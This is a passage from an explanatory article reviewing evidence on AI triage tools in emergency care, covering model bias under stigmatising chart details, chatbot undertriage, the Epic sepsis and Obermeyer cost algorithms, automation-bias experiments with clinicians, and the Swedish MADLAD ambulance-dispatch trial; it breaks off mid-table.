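Ashour and El-Banna also estimated that AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits, but produce 45 to 120 more false escalations. They projected these figures from assumed illness rates and thresholds, and nobody has observed them in a hospital. At worst, with 120 more false escalations and 12 fewer missed cases, there would be ten false alarms for each additional patient found. That is worthwhile if a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if crowding reduces the ratio to five.

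Sax and colleagues found that nurses in northern California hospitals missed many of these patients too. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, points out that nurses in that study undertriaged patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often. Software could find a recent intensive care stay in the patient's chart, so a tool might catch some of the errors nurses make, even if nurses can catch others that the tool makes.

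### One changed detail in the record

Averages can hide errors that affect particular groups of patients. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas looked for such errors by changing single details in real emergency records. Their paper, *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

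UT Southwestern's own account, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), describes a test using records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. The researchers paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, although only one in each pair later deteriorated. They asked three open-source language models which patient should have priority. With neutral clinical information, all three models, well over half the time, chose the patient who would deteriorate.

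The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and asked again, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that describing the patient as a frequent emergency visitor caused harmful changes with every model and both hospitals' records. This label switched the choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, depending on the model and hospital, and a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful change.

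Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. In one pair, the neutral phrase was "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" and the stigmatising one was "17 visits in the past 12 months". In another, they were "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These pairs differ in content as well as tone, so some of the effect may come from the extra facts. The effect is still harmful, because these patients were about to deteriorate.

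A nurse may not correct this error, because she reads the same chart. UT Southwestern notes a similar pattern in human triage of patients whom staff call "frequent flyers". If the nurse discounts the same patient as the model does, she will not override its recommendation.

Other tests have changed only the patient's sex. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) compared five language models, and all of them changed the urgency level they assigned more often than the 5% allowed for random variation. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in 12.0% of cases, and the changes put women at the less urgent level about twice as often as men. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of cases, with only a weak difference between the sexes, which makes it hard to rely on for any patient.

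In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same symptoms (a persistent headache, blurred vision, visual disturbances and morning nausea) and varied the patient's age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent young men to the emergency room in 96.7% of trials and young women in 6.7%. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared at age 65.

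The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain without a tumour. For men, they kept a tumour or other growth as a possibility. The condition is more common in women of childbearing age, so the models were using a real statistical pattern. Their error was basing the urgency on the most likely diagnosis when a more dangerous one was still possible. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the result cannot show how often this happens with other complaints.

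### A consumer chatbot's advice

A member of the public who asks a chatbot about symptoms usually has no clinician to check the answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

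Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions. The researchers made 16 versions of each by varying race, sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This gave 960 answers. Three physicians had decided in advance how urgent each case was. The table shows the results for the 30 descriptions with a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
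|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported 51.6% figure for emergencies comes from only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 answers. Across all six conditions, it undertriaged in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

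The asthma case shows an error that a clinician could catch by reading the chatbot's explanation. A 36-year-old man had used his inhaler four times without full relief, and in one version of the case his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. Fast breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide during an asthma attack, so a raised level suggests the patient is tiring. The chatbot identified this as an early sign of trouble but recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the man could still speak in full sentences.

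More information did not always help. For cases that needed only monitoring at home, adding test results and vital signs cut the share of overly urgent recommendations from 95.3% to 34.4%. For ketoacidosis, however, the study's supplementary tables show more undertriage with added information. The chatbot undertriaged the condition in none of 16 answers based on symptoms alone and in five of 16 when it also had laboratory results, some of which it described as reassuring. The numbers are small, but they show how a few normal results can distract from an abnormal one.

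Comments from friends and relatives also influenced the chatbot. When two neighbouring urgency levels were both acceptable, a comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the changed recommendations were still acceptable. The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule out an important one.

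### How later models score

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the basic version of the same 60 cases. With the original instructions, the models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health.

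The error rate for emergencies depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. The models undertriaged emergencies in 17% of answers when they had to choose one of four letters, as in the original test. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages from patients and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. With the same messages and a forced choice of letter, it was 21%. Every free-text answer scored as undertriage told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring system treated as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. Many answers also told patients to check something and seek faster care if it was abnormal, but a test with only one message cannot score what happens next.

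These results make the original 51.6% a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail in emergencies, but they don't show that the advice is safe. A person having a severe asthma attack may not be able to wait for a same-day appointment. Another test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care than was needed in 8% of its answers to high-risk questions about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. That test used different cases, so its figures can't be used to measure how much the models have improved.

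Some language models also assign too few patients to level 1, the most urgent level of the ESI scale. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini-3-Flash put only 1.6% of patients at level 1, although 16.8% belonged there, and it put 78% of the true level 1 patients at level 2. A nurse would probably notice this error, because level 1 patients need lifesaving treatment immediately.

### The Epic sepsis model

Two older cases involve tools that hospitals were already using. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

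At the threshold the researchers studied, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis, and doctors often already knew about those patients. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

One reason was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order can raise the score when a warning is no longer much use. A Michigan study in *NEJM AI* in 2024 counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. With those scores, the model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

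The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* in *Science*. The algorithm helped hospitals choose patients for a programme that gave extra support to people with complex needs. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

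That assumption was less accurate for Black patients. With the same number of chronic illnesses as white patients, they generated about $1,800 less in medical costs a year, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients near the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

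The algorithm predicted cost fairly accurately for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem. Doctors could also influence who joined the programme, but the researchers found that doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, demanding that the company show the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it.

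### Which failures a person at the bedside could notice

These and similar failures fall into six types. Missing input is the easiest for a person to notice, because the nurse can often see or hear what the tool did not receive. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 invented cases from the pilgrimage to Mecca. Adding artificial conversations with the patients to its input reduced undertriage by 79.7%, though real conversations might help less.

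Wrong input is also often easy to notice. A sensor on a cold finger can give a falsely low oxygen reading, but a nurse who sees that the patient is breathing comfortably can take the reading again. She is less likely to notice an error in an old diagnosis or a medication list, because she may see nothing in the patient that contradicts it.

An unfamiliar patient is one unlike those in the tool's training data. A nurse can see that someone is pregnant or has a rare disease, but she usually can't tell how many such patients the developers included. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar patients better than conventional machine learning did. A nurse who sees a few alerts a day can't reliably measure the problem when her whole hospital differs from the places where developers built the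 model, as may have happened with Epic's model.

When a model is built to predict the wrong outcome, the error is almost impossible to notice from one patient, because the score may predict that outcome accurately. But a clinician who knows which outcome the model predicts can recognise some of the patients it will rank badly, such as those with severe allergic reactions if it predicts hospital admission.

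Learned prejudice is also hard for a nurse to notice, because the nurse can't see what the tool would have recommended for someone else with the same symptoms. Researchers can make that comparison by changing one detail about the patient. Nurses may also share the prejudice, since their own triage decisions differ by the patient's race, and a model trained on those decisions can learn the same pattern.

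Drift means that a tool gets worse over time because patients, treatments or record-keeping change. A slow decline is hard for individual staff to notice, but a sudden one can be obvious. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts because the arrival of patients with COVID-19 had led to so many false alarms.

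## Experiments with simulated cases: how clinicians respond to wrong advice

A tool's error harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Hospital records rarely show how often clinicians catch such errors, because nobody knows what each clinician would have decided without the advice. Researchers can study this by giving clinicians simulated cases with known answers and wrong advice on some of them.

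In the standard design, every participant reads the same short written cases, which give the patient's history, examination findings and test results. A computer randomly assigns each participant to get either sound advice or advice into which the researchers have inserted errors. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in scores between the two groups is probably due to the errors.

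Some researchers instead compare how the same clinicians do with right and wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment of this kind, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

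| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points in the most experienced group. No real AI was involved, so these figures measure how radiologists react to advice they think comes from a computer.

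### Trained physicians and planted errors

Training might protect doctors from such errors. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to check their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. In a trial registry, Lahore University of Management Sciences described the errors as subtle but said that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

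The main score in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan the researchers registered in advance, gave physicians points for their final diagnosis and for listing plausible alternatives, citing findings for and against each one, and choosing sensible next steps.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include some physicians who did not use the advice.

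Only half of the flawed group's cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the planted errors led to a drop of about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Most tools in use should err in fewer than half of cases. If comparable errors appeared in 5% of cases, the average drop would be about 1.4 points. But this estimate assumes that doctors are as likely to catch an error when errors are rare as when they are common, and a doctor who has just seen 50 sound recommendations may check the next one less carefully.

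The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether these physicians would have done better alone. In the same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians worked with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that they also rejected or overlooked some good advice.

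A doctor can reach the same wrong answer as the tool independently, so counting every match as automation bias would exaggerate the effect of the advice. To measure that effect, researchers need a comparison group that diagnoses the same cases without seeing the wrong advice.

### A warning and a traffic light

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), the Pakistani team of Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a trial of a possible remedy. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone's recommendations contained three planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw a note of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a confidence score with a coloured light.

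According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the score was the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly as large as the loss in the first trial. Since the physicians saw the accuracy note and the lights together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

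The lights may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's answers, so the three models had a good chance of detecting the errors. When a model makes its own mistake, similar models may make the same one and rate the answer highly. A doctor who sees a green light would then have even less reason to check. A confidence display did not help in live ambulance dispatch.

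### Explanations that persuade

Developers often add explanations so that people can judge whether a recommendation makes sense. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four ways of presenting advice on skin images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

In one experiment, 623 members of the public looked at 12 images each and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the images and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

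| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, because the AI was usually right. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would raise accuracy as long as the AI was wrong on fewer than about 39% of images.

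Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed cancers, which are much more serious. Averaged over all four kinds of advice, people became about 11 points more accurate on harmless moles but only about one point more accurate on melanomas, so the AI mainly helped them avoid false alarms.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in more difficult images. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when the AI gave only its prediction and 17.7 when it added a written explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the physicians were so seldom right unaided that their accuracy could hardly have fallen much.

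The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task, and classed more of the students as "deferential", meaning that they gave no correct final answers when the AI was wrong. This measure mixes trust with ability, because someone who doesn't recognise the diseases will also get those cases wrong. That overlap may partly explain why deferential participants had done worse before seeing any advice.

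Written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, who became better at judging when they were right. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. This could be useful even if accuracy stays the same, because a clinician who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague to look at the patient.

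Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), found a more favourable result. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with scans, and left GPT-4's own errors in its advice. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from a brief answer (5.0 points) and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

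Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. That fell to about 30% with either step-by-step reasoning or a brief answer. The step-by-step answers were right slightly more often than the brief ones (80% of cases against 75%), but radiologists still did better with the step-by-step answers after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

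The timing of the advice may matter too. In the skin study, some participants saw the AI's advice before making any decision. This raised the deferential share by 19 points among physicians with written explanations, although average final accuracy was about the same in either order. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that the researchers propose making users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped most when doctors saw them before forming their own ideas. Early advice can remind a doctor of a forgotten disease, but it can also keep the doctor from thinking of others.

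### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors might learn to distrust a bad tool by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians across two experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

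The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the correct answer was 50 for both.

The labels looked accurate because physicians followed them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only about 14 of the others, because fewer of them got the drug. A physician could discover the error only by comparing treated patients across the two groups. Triage levels can mislead in a similar way if patients ranked as urgent do better because staff treat them sooner.

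In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The labels no longer affected recovery, yet physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, though the correct rating was zero for both groups. They had left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few cases to compare with the treated ones.

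Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this trust may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. With a familiar illness, they could have checked the labels against what they already knew. But they also rated the drug wrongly, even though they had seen enough recoveries to rate it more accurately.

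In the first experiment, physicians with a more favourable view of AI did not follow the labels significantly more than others. This conflicts with the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), in which clinicians' trust consistently predicted whether they accepted advice. If the experiment's result holds elsewhere, a hospital can't identify the staff most likely to follow a bad tool by asking how much they trust AI.

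### When doctors give good advice too little weight

Other experiments found the opposite problem, with clinicians failing to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so many of the physicians who had the model evidently had access to better answers than the ones they gave.

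Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the reason. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the chance of various diseases. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists, because many of these diseases have no definitive test.

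The AI, introduced in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. Clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI had not seen.

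Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explained the results. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came partly from the same image. Suppose a disease is as likely as not, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the AI reports 67% because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new. Treating its report as separate evidence would double the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. (These figures are invented.)

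In the researchers' model, double counting can make a radiologist less accurate with the AI than without it, whereas giving the AI too little weight only reduces its benefit. They calculate that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless training can correct these mistakes. This supports systems that decide in advance who handles each case, although the reason here is that radiologists have difficulty combining the AI's opinion with their own.

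The same clinician can trust a tool both too much and too little. A doctor who follows 60% of recommendations, whether they are right or wrong, would be found to follow too much bad advice in a study with planted errors and to reject too much good advice in a study with an excellent tool. Trusting the tool more or less overall would reduce one problem but worsen the other, so she needs a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The 2026 review of factors in AI-assisted decisions found that clinicians often could not do this reliably.

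In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's diagnosis, and could then change their answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of those. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted it and 32% of those where they rejected it. Professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, less often than trainees did, but even they were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

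### When a person and an AI beat both alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task, including medical ones. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they involve older systems than today's. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

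The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single earlier study:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
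| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. That would make their overrides more accurate, as the override formula requires. As models improve, more tasks may become like the hotel reviews, unless people have outside information.

Across these experiments, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference on average. A 2026 reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offers one possible reason, which is that most of the studies never told participants whether their answers were right. When studies combined explanations with such feedback, people working with AI tended to do better than either did alone, whereas explanations without feedback were associated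 with worse results. The studies also differed in other ways, so the feedback may not be the cause. The physicians who treated the fictitious patients got immediate feedback, but most still failed to learn that the labels were wrong.

### From diagnosis to triage

Most of these experiments asked for a diagnosis, whereas a triage nurse has to decide how long a patient can safely wait, often without knowing the diagnosis. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, included a triage question. They showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. They randomly assigned each physician to see either a white man or a Black woman perform the same script.

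The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. At first, 12% of the physicians chose this. Another 62% ordered an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% scheduled a return visit in a week. The physicians then read GPT-4's advice and could change their answers. Average accuracy over four questions, two of them about treatment, rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

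These physicians were willing to change their minds, and doing so usually helped. But no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering rather than from the advice. The advice was also good, with no planted errors. When the researchers tried a later version of ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Given that advice, equally willing physicians would have had less reason to correct their undertriage, and some might have abandoned the right answer.

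Evidence on nurses is scarce. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Nurses may doubt a tool's advice and still follow it, perhaps because they have no quick way to check it.

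Written cases also give the person and the tool nearly the same facts. A nurse at the desk can notice that a patient has turned grey or can't finish a sentence, but written cases don't test whether she would trust those signs over the tool's recommendation. These experiments may therefore underestimate how much overrides can help. On the other hand, the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, whereas a triage nurse with a full waiting room has far less time to question a recommendation. What a patient says can also mislead clinicians, and in the chest-pain study, some physicians who chose too little urgency said they were reassured that the symptoms had gone away.

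## Randomised trials in dispatch centres and emergency departments

A few research teams have tested triage tools on real patients in randomised trials. A computer randomly selects the cases in which staff see the tool's output, and staff make the final decision in every case. Randomisation avoids a weakness of before-and-after studies in hospitals, where other changes may coincide with the tool's introduction.

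Randomised trials of automated triage are rare in dispatch centres and emergency departments. Saleem and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluations of AI decision support in emergency departments, and only eight had tested a tool live or on new patients as they arrived. For ambulance dispatch, the review *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (2026) found few studies of that kind and named one randomised trial, from Copenhagen. A Swedish dispatch trial, MADLAD, followed in March 2026. It gives the best evidence so far on overrides, because the researchers know whom the dispatcher chose, whom the tool would have chosen, and how ill each patient was when a crew arrived.

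### The next free ambulance

MADLAD ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in Uppsala and, for the last six months, in neighbouring Västmanland. The two regions have about 499,000 people and, at the busiest hours, 32 ambulances. The trial covered adults whom a nurse had judged to be low priority. Ambulance shortages mostly affect these patients, because the centres usually hold back one ambulance for calls that need lights and sirens.

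When an ambulance came free during a shortage, the dispatcher ticked the names of the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. The screen then showed the tool's recommendation in a random half of these shortages. Spangler and colleagues stated in the trial registration that staff were encouraged, but not required, to follow the tool's ranking.

The researchers judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness. They calculated it from the first vital signs the ambulance crew recorded, or from hospital readings if the crew had recorded none. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or to one tied for the highest.

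| Who chose the patient | Sickest patient went first |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers who saw the tool's choice | 68.3% |
| Tool when confident, dispatchers otherwise (estimate) | 71.8% |
| Tool every time (estimate) | 72.2% |

The trial itself compared the second and third rows. Showing the tool's choice raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, or about one more correct choice in every 17 shortages. Dispatchers were also faster with the tool, taking a median of 96 seconds from pressing the button to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this analysis of speed in advance.

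Neither the dispatchers nor the tool did very well. Without help, dispatchers beat random choice by only about seven points. Spangler and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how hard it is to judge patients by telephone, and nurses had already sorted these patients into the same broad priority.

### How firm the result is

The gain only just reached statistical significance. The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63 and a p-value of 0.047. About 4% to 5% of patients had a vital sign missing even after the researchers searched hospital records, so a statistical program filled the gaps with plausible, partly random values. Spangler and colleagues found that restarting the program with a different random number could move the result to either side of the usual cutoff for significance.

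They had also planned to include 1,500 shortages but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. This is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, which tends to exaggerate an effect, but it still left the trial too small to reliably detect the difference they were looking for.

Dispatchers had entered 1,845 shortages. The researchers removed 250 because a patient later declined to take part, and another 350, all but one because the dispatcher compared the same patients again before sending anyone an ambulance. Of those 350, 200 were in the group without the tool, more than chance would easily explain. Some dispatchers may have repeated the comparison hoping to see a recommendation. If so, they wanted the tool's advice, even though they did not always follow it.

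Results on other measures also favoured the tool. At the Uppsala centre, the patient who got the first ambulance had the worst combined outcome in 69.6% of shortages with the tool and 63.0% without it. The combined outcome covered the crew's findings and treatment, urgent transport, hospital admission and death. The tool probably improved dispatchers' choices, but the true improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice what the trial found. The trial did not test whether patients recovered better as a result.

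### What the overrides cost

Dispatchers who saw the tool's choice overrode it in 19.1% of shortages. Spangler and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had always followed it, the sickest patient would have gone first in 72.2% of shortages instead of 68.3%.

The whole 3.9-point difference comes from the overridden cases, so the override formula gives h − m as about −20 points (3.9 divided by 19.1%). In those cases, the tool's choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than the dispatcher's. If every comparison had involved two patients with different scores, this gap would mean the tool was right in 60% of the overridden cases and the dispatcher in 40%.

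The 20-point figure is a calculation from the published percentages. Dispatchers saw the tool's choice in 660 shortages and overrode it in about 126. Among those overrides, the tool's choice was correct about 26 more times than the dispatcher's. With so few overrides, chance could have moved the figure by roughly 15 points in either direction.

In the group without the tool, dispatchers chose the patient with the highest risk score in 54.0% of shortages, so they disagreed with the hidden recommendation in the other 46.0%. If the tool was as accurate in this group as in the other, which random assignment makes likely, it would have been right about 21 percentage points more often than the dispatchers when they disagreed. Showing dispatchers the recommendation more than halved the number of disagreements but barely changed the tool's advantage within them.

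Dispatchers therefore seem to have dropped correct overrides about as readily as incorrect ones. If they could have told them apart, the overrides they kept should have been more accurate than the ones they dropped. Clinicians in the experiments with written cases had similar trouble telling good advice from bad. As dispatchers gained practice during the trial, the researchers found no clear change in how often they followed the tool and no improvement in the choices they made without it.

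### Red and orange

The red or orange mark beside the tool's choice showed the model's confidence, so dispatchers could have used it to judge where an override was most likely to help.

| Model's confidence | Dispatchers followed the tool | Tool's choice was correct |
|---|---|---|
| High (red) | 81.7% | 78.5% |
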